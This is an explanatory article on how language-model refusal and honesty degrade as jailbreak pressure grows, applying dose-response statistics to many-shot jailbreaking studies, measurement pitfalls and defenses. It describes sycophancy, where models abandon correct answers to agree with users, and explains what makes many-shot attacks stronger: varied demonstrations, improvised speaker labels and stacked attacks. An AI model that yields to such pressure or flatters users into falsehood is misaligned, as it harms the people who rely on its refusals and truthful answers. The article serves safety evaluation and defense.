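# How refusal and honesty in language models fail as adversarial pressure increases

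## What a dose-response curve says about a safety behavior

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. After its initial training, it will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further, on sample answers and people's ratings of answers, to refuse harmful requests and tell the truth. Both behaviors sometimes fail under pressure. Some users disguise, repeat or pad out a harmful request until the model complies, which researchers call jailbreaking. Others insist on something false until the model abandons a correct answer to agree with them, a failure researchers call sycophancy.

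Refusal and honesty can fail under adversarial pressure, but it is less clear how the failures increase as the pressure does. This matters to anyone who tests a model before release. If refusals weaken gradually, a mild test gives some warning of what a harsher one would find, but it gives none if they hold up to some level of pressure and then fail abruptly.

### Refusal and honesty as trained tendencies

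A language model refuses a request with some probability, which training raises or lowers. Small details of the training answers shift the point at which the model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on a bare statement of refusal, a reason for declining, or both. The models trained on reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe on harmful ones. A refusal statement early in the training answers made models oversensitive to requests that merely look harmful.

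Chance also affects each answer a model gives. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models, twenty times each, changing only the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Another model labeled the answers as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once in the twenty runs. Labels changed most often for requests about copyrighted text and hardly ever for requests about self-harm. Some of this is noise in the labeling, since two judging models agreed on only 89% of the answers they both labeled. The tested models were also small by current standards, at 7 to 12 billion parameters. Still, none of the requests included an attack, so even without adversarial pressure, whether a model refuses can depend partly on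 chance. Developers train for honesty by the same methods, so there is little reason to expect it to be more consistent than refusal.

Pressure, then, is whatever moves that probability in the wrong direction. Experimenters count it in five ways:

- demonstrations, meaning invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which the tester places before the real request (many-shot jailbreaking);
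- attempts at the same request;
- turns of a conversation in which the user keeps pressing;
- the rated persuasive strength of a message;
- the length of the context, in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

In toxicology, a dose-response curve plots the effect of a substance (the response) against the amount given (the dose). Here, the dose is the measured amount of adversarial pressure, and the response is the measured failure of the safety behavior, recorded as a yes or no, a graded score or a probability.

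### The S-shaped curve, its midpoint and its slope

The dose of a poison needed to kill varies among animals of the same species. In *The Error of Determination of Toxicity*, Trevan (1927) reported that 0.38 milligrams of cocaine per 20 grams of body weight killed about one mouse in ten and 0.49 milligrams killed half, but a mouse still had some chance of surviving until the dose reached 0.85 or 0.9. Plotted against the dose, the percentage killed forms a stretched S. Pharmacologists of the early twentieth century usually stated toxicity as a "minimal lethal dose", which implied that one amount killed nearly every animal of a species and a slightly smaller amount killed none. Trevan proposed replacing this with the LD50, the dose that kills 50% of a large group. For effects other than death, the dose that produces the effect in half the group is called the median effective dose.

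A common formula for such a curve is

P(d) = dʰ / (D₅₀ʰ + dʰ)

where d is the dose, P(d) the share of cases that respond, D₅₀ the median effective dose and h the slope. Against the logarithm of the dose this is the logistic curve. It describes behavior as readily as poisoning: *Behavioral paradigm for the evaluation of stimulation-evoked somatosensory perception thresholds in rats* applies it to how often rats detect a stimulus as its strength rises.

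In insulin research, *A more holistic view of the logarithmic dose–response curve offers greater insights* uses the midpoint to measure potency and the slope at the midpoint to measure how switch-like the response is. To go from 10% failure to 90%, the dose must grow by a factor of 81 to the power 1/h. That is an 81-fold increase when h = 1, a threefold increase when h = 4, and an increase of about 25% when h = 20. Better safety training might move the midpoint from 16 demonstrations to 64 without changing the slope. It would then take four times as many demonstrations to reach any given failure rate, but the model would fail just as gradually or suddenly as before.

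The dispute over whether failure is gradual or sudden is about the slope, which is harder to estimate than the midpoint. *Why the Same Dose of Botulinum Toxin A Is Less Predictable* refits published clinical data for one botulinum product and estimates a slope of 1.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 2.53. Under the formula, going from a 10% to a 90% response takes a sixfold increase in dose at the top of that interval and a nearly 8,000-fold increase at the bottom. Tests at a handful of doses can determine the midpoint fairly well but leave the slope very uncertain.

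*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) pushed a model's internal activity along various directions associated with refusal and recorded refusals at each strength. The dose in this experiment increases refusal rather than reducing it. Directions tied to safety and content policy produced steep curves that leveled off early, while directions tied to a model's lack of ability, or to vague requests, produced gentler curves. The slope can therefore differ between types of refusal within the same model.

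### The threshold of one request and the curve of many

In toxicology, an S-shaped dose-response curve usually reflects differences in susceptibility between individuals, not a typical individual weakening slowly at first, then quickly, until it has no resistance left. *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve* (Bliss, 1935) assumes that each animal has its own smallest lethal dose, so a given dose kills every animal whose smallest lethal dose is at or below it. The curve is steepest near 50% mortality because intermediate susceptibility is the most common.

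The same distinction applies to language models. The threshold is the dose at which one request or conversation changes from safe to unsafe, and the population curve shows the share of many requests or conversations that have failed at each dose. The two are easy to confuse on a single chart.

A population dose-response curve can rise smoothly even when every request in the population fails abruptly. Suppose each of 100 harmful requests has a threshold number of demonstrations, below which the model always refuses and above which it always complies. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 256 demonstrations, each of the eight doublings contains an average of 100/8 = 12.5 thresholds. The model then complies with 12.5% of the requests at 2 demonstrations, 25% at 4, 37.5% at 8, 50% at 16 (the median effective dose) and 100% at 256.

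If the same 100 thresholds all fell between 15 and 17 demonstrations, the population curve would be nearly vertical, although each request would behave as it did before. Trevan had already concluded that the curve for a poison comes closer to vertical as the variation between individuals shrinks. The slope of a population curve depends on the tester's choice of requests as well as on the model. A benchmark that mixes mild requests with appalling ones will tend to show gradual failure, whether each request fails gradually or abruptly.

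A single run of each request would also trace the same line, give or take sampling noise, if all 100 requests were alike and each one's chance of failing rose by 12.5 points per doubling. Averages can hide such differences. *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally using threshold inhibition surfaces* describes four simulated cell populations with different amounts of internal variety, whose average dose-response curves were practically indistinguishable. The differences appeared only when the researchers counted how many individual cells had fallen below a set level of activity at each dose. In *Dose-Incidence Relationships Derived from Superposition of Distributions of Individual Susceptibility*, Lutz, Lutz and Andersen (2005) combined a straight-line effect inside each cell with a bell-shaped spread of tolerances between cells, and the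 spread made the population curve S-shaped.

Trevan could not measure one mouse's threshold directly, because a mouse's sensitivity probably shifts from day to day and repeated doses accumulate. A language model with fixed weights and no memory feature starts every new conversation in the same state, so a tester can give it the same request many times at every dose. Larsen's results suggest that there will sometimes be a band of doses at which the safety behavior fails on only some runs. The dose at which it fails half the time is then a natural threshold, though only for one wording of the request. Safety evaluations often report overall refusal rates, which, according to *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), obscure how slight changes in wording affect refusals.

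### Risk at the next step and failure so far

Attempts and turns come one after another, which brings in a second way to misread a curve. The hazard is the chance of failing at the next step for a case that has not failed yet. The cumulative failure rate is the share of cases that have failed at least once by a given step. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, who studied models under pressure to abandon correct answers, write the link between them as a product. If h(t) is the hazard at turn t, the share of conversations still intact after turn T is

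S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and the cumulative failure rate is 1 − S(T).

Suppose the hazard is 5% on every turn. After 5 turns, 23% of conversations have failed. The share reaches 40% after 10 turns, just over half after 14, and 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%, after 25. A chart of these shares climbs only because the model has had more chances to fail, though it could be misread as showing that the model weakens over the conversation. The curve also flattens without the model becoming more resistant. Of 100 conversations, 5 fail on the first turn and only one or two on the twenty-fifth, because fewer than 30 remain by then.

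*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found this confusion in the research literature. The usual summary of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it obtains an unsafe answer. In one published comparison, one method had an ASR of 89% and another had 31%. The first method was in effect credited with a success if any of 392 sampled answers was unsafe, while the second had only one sample per request. If each sample has a 1% chance of being unsafe, 392 independent samples will include at least one unsafe answer 98% of the time.

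Toxicologists have two families of models for this choice between fixed thresholds and repeated chances. *Calibration and validation of toxicokinetic-toxicodynamic models for three neonicotinoids* describes both. Under "individual tolerance", each animal dies as soon as the poison passes its own threshold. Under "stochastic death", all animals share one threshold, above which they die at random at a certain rate. For stochastic death, a European *Scientific Opinion on the state of the science on pesticide risk assessment* converts total mortality to daily risk: if a share m dies over d days, the daily risk p satisfies (1 − m) = (1 − p)ᵈ. Mortality of 80% over a week therefore means a daily risk of about 20%. Both models can fit that week's deaths but differ in what they predict afterward. Under stochastic death, further exposure keeps killing survivors, whereas under individual tolerance,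 survivors can withstand the same dose again, provided the first one did not weaken them.

The observed hazard can fall over time even if each individual's hazard is constant, so a decline doesn't show that the survivors are becoming more resistant. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) gives an example. Half the patients in an imaginary trial have a constant death rate of 0.5 per unit of time, and the other half have a constant rate of 0.1. The rate for the whole group starts at the average, 0.3, and falls toward 0.1 because the higher-risk patients tend to die first. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) makes the same point about released prisoners. Their rate of reoffending declines with time since release, which could mean that individuals reform, or only that the incorrigible ones have already reoffended.

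The same sorting can happen among conversations. Suppose half carry a 10% risk of failure on every turn and the other half carry none. The average hazard on the first turn is 5%, as in the earlier example. By turn 25, however, only 46% of the conversations have failed instead of 72%, and the hazard among the survivors has dropped below 1%, even though no single conversation became safer. Li and colleagues found that a conversation whose subject has already drifted a long way is less likely to fail next, which they take as evidence that models adapt. Models may adapt, but the finding calls for care because conversations that last long enough to drift far are also the ones that were harder to break.

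This kind of sorting can't explain a rising hazard, because it can only lower the observed hazard. If the hazard rises, either some individual cases are becoming more fragile or the later steps are harsher than the early ones. Experimenters can separate these explanations to some extent. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which studied AI agents facing a sequence of attack strategies, gave each harmful task its own baseline hazard so that differences in task difficulty would not be mistaken for an effect of the attacker's language. Experimenters also need to account for cases that don't fail before the test ends. Li and colleagues stopped at eight turns, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) followed agents for twenty steps. Statisticians call a case that outlasts the test "censored." It might still fail later, so counting it as safe would be an unsupported assumption.

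### How scoring and axes change the shape

All the curves so far have counted failure as yes or no, often by applying a cut-off to a finer-grained score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark reports only how often a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ. For example, a judge might rate harmfulness from 0 to 1, and its rating for one request might rise by 0.1 with every doubling of demonstrations, from 0.05 at one demonstration to 0.45 at 16 and 0.55 at 32. With a cut-off of 0.5, the request counts as safe up to 16 demonstrations and unsafe at 32, even though the rating rises by the same amount at every doubling.

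Probabilities can mislead in a similar way. Researchers often record the negative log-likelihood of a particular answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a lower value means a likelier answer. When this value falls steadily, the probability grows exponentially. A fall from 6.9 to 4.6 raises the probability from 0.1% to 1%, a second fall of the same size raises it to 10%, and a third would raise it to 100%.

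Machine-learning researchers have debated this effect in abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). They were right about some cases. But *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained on addition from different random starts fell into distinct clusters even under a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports sharp transitions in the learning of facts that persist in validation loss, which is also continuous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden transitions and not others. These findings concern skills that models gain in training, so they cannot settle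 how refusals fail under pressure, but they do rule out the assumption that scoring explains either every cliff or none.

Graded scoring is useful when a failure can be partial. The attack success rate is too coarse for some purposes, and *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reviews alternatives that rate answers from 0 to 1 or split a harmful request into weighted parts and credit each part separately. Larsen's three labels show how much the cut-off can change a result. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, complied fully in 5.9% of answers and partially in another 10.9%, so its failure rate is 17% if partial answers count as failures and 6% if they don't. Other outcomes have no degrees. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* gives the example of malformations, which are often either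 present or absent. Whether an agent has sent a forbidden payment is presumably also a yes/no matter, in which case a yes/no score loses no information.

The judge also makes errors. If it flags a share TPR of the unsafe answers and a share FPR of the safe ones, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% makes a curve that runs from 0 to 100% appear to run from 10 to 90%. This distortion is easy to correct. A worse problem arises if the judge's error rates change with the dose, for example because heavy pressure produces longer or stranger answers. The errors can then give the curve a shape that the model's behavior does not have.

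The shape of a dose-response curve also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Bliss favored a logarithmic dose scale because susceptibility tends to vary in proportions rather than in equal steps, and on that scale lopsided mortality curves usually became symmetrical. But Lutz and colleagues point out that a logarithmic scale also turns a plain saturating curve, which climbs fastest at the start and then levels off, into an S. The two worked examples above show how this changes the way a safety result looks.

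| Dose (demonstrations or turns) | Failed by this dose: evenly spaced thresholds, in demonstrations | Failed by this dose: constant 5% risk per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 25% | 19% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 34% |
| 16 | 50% | 56% |
| 32 | 62.5% | 81% |
| 64 | 75% | 96% |
| 128 | 87.5% | over 99% |
| 256 | 100% | over 99% |

When the doses are spaced by doublings, as in the table, the evenly spaced thresholds give a straight line. On an ordinary axis, the same curve reaches 50% within the first 16 demonstrations and takes another 240 to reach 100%, which looks like early collapse followed by strong resistance. The constant risk gives a curve that flattens from the first turn on an ordinary axis, with no sign of a threshold. On a logarithmic axis, that curve rises 5 points between turns 1 and 2 and 25 points between turns 16 and 32, so a reader could easily think the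 model resisted for a while and then gave way.

### Three questions to ask of any curve

The five kinds of dose overlap. A prompt with 256 demonstrations is also a long context, and a twentieth turn adds text as well as insistence. When a curve is plotted against one kind of dose, another kind may be causing its shape unless the experimenters held that other kind fixed.

A 50% failure rate at some dose can mean that the safety behavior fails on half the runs of every request, or that it always fails on half the requests and never on the rest. An attacker who can retry will soon succeed on every request in the first case, but only on half of them in the second.

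Experimenters can derive a log-probability, a harm rating and a yes/no verdict from the same answers, so a claim that a model failed "suddenly" means little unless they report which measure they used and how they spaced the doses.

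## Experiments that add demonstrations of bad behavior

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without being retrained, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, after a list of English words with their French translations, it will usually translate the next English word too. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability against the model's safety training by putting invented harmful questions with compliant answers in the prompt. Each question and answer is one demonstration, or "shot". The number of shots is easy to count and can range from zero to as many as fit in the model's context window, the text it can read at once.

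*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a study done mostly at Anthropic, measured the effect over hundreds of demonstrations. Others had tried the attack with a handful, but context windows had little room for more. At the start of 2023 they held about 4,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's blog post about the study, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). A little over a year later, some held a million or more.

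### Failure rates from one demonstration to 256

The demonstrations came from a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no training to refuse. Anil and colleagues shuffled them, laid them out as a dialogue, added the target question and sent the whole text to the model as a single message. They used three families of questions:

- harmful requests in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods;
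- yes/no questions that test whether a model professes traits such as psychopathy;
- harmless questions, where the failure is that the model insults the user.

Only the harmful requests measure refusal directly. The personality questions and the insults measure how readily a model takes on a character that its developers trained it to avoid.

Most of the runs used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. According to the study's summary, the attack on this model never works with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256, but the detailed rates for harmful requests are less clear-cut.

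| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

At 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 still refused most of the violent or hateful requests and more than a quarter of those about deception, so "consistently" overstates the result for these requests. "Never" is doubtful for the insults, because Claude 2.0 was insulting users more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations. After 256, it did so more than 90% of the time. On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models tested (Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, and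 Mistral 7B) give the harmful answer almost every time.

The median effective dose for one model under one attack ranged from about 8 demonstrations for insults to more than 205 for violent or hateful requests. A single number for "many-shot robustness" would therefore depend mostly on which questions the tester chose.

The failure rate for harmful requests rises gradually. Fitting the standard S-shaped curve to the deception rates from 8 demonstrations upward gives a slope h of about 1.6, which means that going from 10% failure to 90% takes roughly fifteen times as many demonstrations. The final questions were the same for every number of demonstrations, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. But the curve combines results from many requests, so each request may still have a sharp threshold.

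The zeros at the top of the table are also uncertain. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each category had 256 questions. Zero failures in 256 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of just over 1%. The classifier that sorted refusals from harmful answers was also only about 98% accurate, so readers can't distinguish a rate of 0.4% in the table from zero.

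### A smooth law with a late onset

Counting failures gives little information at low doses, where there are hardly any to count. Anil and colleagues therefore also recorded the probability that the model assigned to one particular harmful answer. A tester can read this off even when the model would almost never write that answer. The average negative log-likelihood followed a power law:

−E[log P] = C · n^(−α) + K

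Here n is the number of demonstrations, P is the probability of the harmful answer and E is the average over questions.

- C sets the overall height. When K is zero, C is the negative log-likelihood after a single demonstration.
- α, the exponent, sets how fast the value falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α).
- K is a floor that the value never drops below, however many demonstrations the tester adds. It caps the probability at e^(−K), so a K of 0.7 would mean a ceiling of about 50%.

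When K is zero, the law is a straight line on log-log axes. Its slope is −α, and its intercept, at n = 1, is log C.

If C = 10, α = 0.5, K = 0 and all questions are alike, each fourfold increase in the number of demonstrations halves the negative log-likelihood.

| Demonstrations | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
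| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

A tester who runs 100 trials at each dose will almost certainly see no failures at 1 demonstration and has about an even chance of seeing any at 4. There will be about 8 failures at 16 demonstrations, 29 at 64 and 54 at 256. The negative log-likelihood falls by the same proportion each time the number of demonstrations quadruples, even where the tester sees no failures. From the counts alone, though, refusal seems to hold until around 10 demonstrations and then start to fail. Anthropic described the Claude 2.0 results this way, with harmful answers increasing once the demonstrations go "beyond a certain number". That fairly describes the failure counts, but the power law has no such threshold.

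The exponent α determines how steeply the probability rises. With K at zero, the probability is exp(−C · n^(−α)), and on a logarithmic axis for n, changing C only shifts this curve left or right. At the curve's steepest point, where the probability is about 37%, an exponent of 0.5 gives a rise of about 13 percentage points per doubling of n. An exponent of 2 would give about 50 points per doubling, which most people would call abrupt. Failure that follows a power law can therefore be abrupt, but anyone who can measure log-probabilities can see it approaching.

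This conversion has two problems on real data. The first is that the mean of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of the mean. Suppose one request has a 50% chance of a harmful answer and another has a one-in-a-million chance. Their average negative log-likelihood is about 7.3, which converts back to a probability of 0.07%, but their average probability is 25%. Whenever the probability differs between requests, converting the averaged curve back understates how often the model fails, sometimes by a lot.

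The other is that P is the probability of one exact text. This hardly matters for a yes/no question, but a harmful request has an enormous number of possible harmful answers, and any one of them, several paragraphs long, is very improbable. For the harmful requests, the negative log-likelihoods that Anil and colleagues plotted are in the hundreds. Read as failure rates, they would imply a practically zero chance of failure at numbers of demonstrations where Claude 2.0 was failing a third of the time. The fitted law shows that the harmful answer keeps getting likelier at a steady rate, but it can't be used to predict the failure rate at 500 demonstrations without also knowing how the likelihood of that answer relates to the failure rate.

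The fit isn't perfect with few demonstrations either. The results follow the straight line only "with enough shots", and at n = 0 the formula gives infinity. Anil and colleagues found that a bounded version, C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, described some of the data better. It has a finite value at n = 0 and stays nearly flat until n approaches the constant n_c, so the first demonstrations have little effect, though the curve bends gradually. They acknowledge that this version may fit better only because it has an extra parameter.

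The same kind of law appeared when more worked examples were added to prompts for six tasks unrelated to safety, including trivia and logic questions. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning with harmful content. Anil and colleagues also give a toy derivation, which assumes that one part of the network averages a signal from all the demonstrations and that the final answer depends on them only through that average. As the number of demonstrations n grows, the random differences between them cancel out, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They did not test whether real models work this way. If real models do, it may be hard to remove the weakness without damaging in-context learning.

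### What moves the curve and what changes its slope

A defense can work by raising C or by lowering α. Raising C shifts the whole curve toward larger numbers of demonstrations. In the example, doubling C from 10 to 20 means that it takes four times as many demonstrations to reach any given failure rate, so the model reaches a 54% failure rate at 1,024 demonstrations instead of 256. Halving α to 0.25 while keeping C at 10 lowers the failure rate at 256 demonstrations from 54% to 8%. If α were zero, additional demonstrations would not help the attacker.

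Ordinary safety training raised the curve's intercept, which made harmful answers less likely at the start, but did not lower the exponent. Anil and colleagues found this both during supervised training on sample answers and during reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They then trained specifically against the attack, using prompts that contained up to ten demonstrations and ended in a harmless answer, and tested with up to 30 demonstrations. Harmful answers again started out less likely but gained just as quickly with each added demonstration. Anthropic concluded that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

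This is the study's most important finding for the question of gradual or sudden failure, but the evidence for it is weaker than the plots make it look. The plots have no error bars because the team chose to show a trend on many datasets rather than estimate it precisely on one. The targeted training results cover a range of 30 demonstrations on models that Anthropic has long since replaced. The study could have missed a modest drop in the exponent. Delaying failure can also be enough to prevent it in practice. If the model would need 5,000 demonstrations to fail and its context window holds 1,000, the attack doesn't work, at least until the developer lengthens the window or the attacker finds a way to lower C.

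Anil and colleagues also found that model size seems to affect the exponent. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from demonstrations and needed fewer of them to fail. On two ordinary question-answering datasets, though, an older family of models fitted a law with the same exponent at every size, so the relation may depend on the task. Changing the labels that mark who is speaking moved the intercept but left the slope about the same. If anything, the unfamiliar labels helped the attacker, perhaps because safety training had used the familiar ones.

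The topic of the demonstrations has a less regular effect. When the target requests were about deception, demonstrations drawn only from the discrimination category had no effect, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as matching ones. In most other categories, mismatched demonstrations produced a lower failure rate than matching ones, though the rate still rose with the number of demonstrations. An attacker therefore doesn't need examples of the exact harm, and a test that draws its demonstrations from one narrow topic may badly understate the risk.

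Combining attacks generally reduces the number of demonstrations needed. When the team added a known jailbreak that pits the model's helpfulness against its caution, harmful answers became more likely at every number of demonstrations. Adding a computer-optimized string of characters had a large effect with no demonstrations and a much smaller one with many. A separate group within the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Using 128 demonstrations succeeded on 31% of requests, compared with 2% for the best earlier method that HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0. Combining attacks raised the success rate to about 40%. Because the number of demonstrations needed depends so strongly on C, even a weak second attack can undo much of the gain from safety training.

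### Attempts to flatten the curve

Defenses that act on the prompt did better than training in the original study. When Anil and colleagues placed warnings before and after the suspicious text, the attack's success rate with 205 demonstrations fell from 61% to 2%, and it stayed low with fewer demonstrations. Placing 20 examples of proper refusals before the prompt only reduced the rate to 54%. A fixed number of good examples probably has less effect as the number of bad ones grows, and the team thought it impractical to keep adding good examples to match each attack. They had not yet measured whether the warnings made the model less useful.

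Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that long-context models are vulnerable to demonstrations of bad behavior without specific countermeasures, and that Meta's countermeasure effectively neutralized even attacks with 256 demonstrations. A later experiment on a small model from the same family gives reason to doubt that the countermeasure is so effective.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study. With their longest prompts, usually 48 demonstrations, judging models rated 21 to 46% of the answers to harmful questions as inappropriate, depending on the dataset, compared with 1 to 8% without demonstrations. On the insult questions, the rate rose from about 2% to 42% with only 4 demonstrations, and to 96% or more with 48. The attack was therefore not "neutralized"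 on these prompts. Meta's result may differ because it tested a larger model or used test prompts closer to its training examples.

They then retrained the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate answer. Half of the training attacks used improvised speaker labels, because a company that hosts a model can strip the standard ones from a user's text and force an attacker to make up others. After this training, 96 to 100% of the answers to the longest attacks were appropriate, whichever labels the attacks used.

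The slope also changed, which contradicts the earlier finding. For attacks with improvised labels, it flattened from −0.022 to −0.013 on one set of harmful questions. On the other two sets and on the insults, it was zero or slightly positive, so more demonstrations no longer made the bad answer more likely. The model could still learn a harmless task from examples. It did as well as before on a standard conversation test and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, though judges preferred the old model's style in long friendly conversations.

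Ackerman and Panickssery credit the improvised labels in the training data, because they found that without them the resistance did not extend beyond the training examples. Another difference between the studies may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so they tested whether resistance carries over to more demonstrations than were used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with 8 to 65 demonstrations and tested on up to 48, so they did not. A line that is flat up to 48 demonstrations could still bend later. They acknowledge this, but point out that the earlier study saw no such bend on larger models with hundreds of demonstrations. On the one dataset where the slope stayed negative, they project that failures would begin at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context they worked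 with. On that dataset, the training delayed failure, as it had in the earlier study.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. Training can flatten the curve over the range of numbers of demonstrations that it covers, but nobody has shown that it does so over a range several times longer. A developer would need to know whether it does before extending a context window.

### What newer models show

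In some later experiments, failures didn't rise steadily as prompts got longer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. When the prompt began with an instruction that encouraged bad behavior, failures peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, and rose again near the maximum length. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until failures rose near that length. A power law with a positive exponent moves in only one direction, so it can't describe the curves with the early peak.

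The early peak appeared mainly when a second attack, the instruction, was also used. It may reflect the instruction's effect weakening as more text follows it. The team also kept only 50 requests, all of which models refused when there was no attack, and this selection makes the curves start near zero. They argue that prompt length matters more than the number of demonstrations, which would make the number of demonstrations the wrong variable to plot. In a comparison that bears on training, Llama 3.1 8B failed less often under harmful demonstrations after its instruction training than before it.

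*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent curves. The experiments used up to 12 harmful demonstrations on models that take both images and text, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. These were the models' failure rates under text attacks:

| Demonstrations | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL 8B |
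|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% | 61.7% |

These models failed far more often than Claude 2.0, which failed on about 1% of harmful requests or fewer after 8 demonstrations, but the results aren't fairly comparable. Zhang and colleagues also altered the wording and images, including those of the final request, to weaken refusals, so theirs is a combined attack even at zero demonstrations. Their categories are broad and include unlicensed legal and financial advice, which many people would not want a model to refuse. In the table, failure still rises with the number of demonstrations on models from 2026, without a visible jump.

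The team explains the rise as a gradual shift of belief between a safe and a harmful mode, and fits a logistic curve in which each demonstration multiplies the odds of failure by a constant. The curve's predictions were off by about 3 percentage points on average for combinations of conditions held back from the fit. That is good, but the GPT-5.4 figures don't quite have the predicted shape. The odds of failure grow by a factor of 3.4 over the first four demonstrations, 1.3 over the next four and 1.6 over the last four. The early demonstrations seem to have more effect, as they would if the effect depended on the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, but it is hard to conclude more from four demonstration counts per model.

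The results support Anil and colleagues on two older questions, the effects of variety and of model size. GPT-5.4 failed on 26% of text requests after eight demonstrations from a single category of harm, and on 42% after eight demonstrations from eight different categories. Kim and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from variety. They suspected that their demonstrations, which came from public datasets, contained little that was new to the models. The effect of model size was similar to that in the Claude 2.0 family. The two larger versions of Qwen3-VL started with lower failure rates than the two smaller ones, but their rates rose by about 40 percentage points over 12 demonstrations, compared with about 34 for the smaller versions.

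Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of harmful demonstrations. When only two of eight were harmful, GPT-5.4 failed on 12% of text requests, hardly more than with no demonstrations. Harmless examples evidently offset harmful ones, so they built a defense that uses a separate detector to rate each incoming prompt, refuses the worst and adds five harmless demonstrations to the doubtful ones. On Qwen3-VL 8B, it cut the success rate of text attacks with eight harmful demonstrations from 53% to 24%, with almost no loss of general ability. But five harmless demonstrations to eight harmful ones is a favorable ratio. The 20 refusals that did so little for Claude 2.0 were used against 205 demonstrations. A result for one number of harmful demonstrations also can't show whether the defense slows the rise in attack success as more are added or only lowers the starting point.

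The published curves for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash go up to only 12 demonstrations, under a combined attack, and there appears to be no public curve for either model that reaches into the hundreds. For newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, there appear to be no public curves at all. Their developers may well have flattened the curve, or added filters that catch a long run of fake dialogue before it reaches the model. Without measurements at large numbers of demonstrations, outsiders can't tell a model whose exponent is near zero from one whose failures start at a few hundred demonstrations.

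## Theories that predict a sudden switch

A tester who wants to use a model's behavior at 12 demonstrations to predict its behavior at 200 needs a theory of where failure sets in. Two research groups have published formulas for a switch point, the dose at which a model goes from mostly good behavior to mostly bad. One group treats demonstrations as evidence about which character the model should play. The other tracks the computations inside the network as it writes an answer. Both groups call the switch sudden, but they mean different things by the word.

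### Demonstrations as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. They assume that the model divides probability between two "latent concepts". One is a target, such as "this assistant is a psychopath", and the other is its complement, which covers every other way the assistant might behave. The model's "belief" in the target is the probability it gives to answers that match the target.

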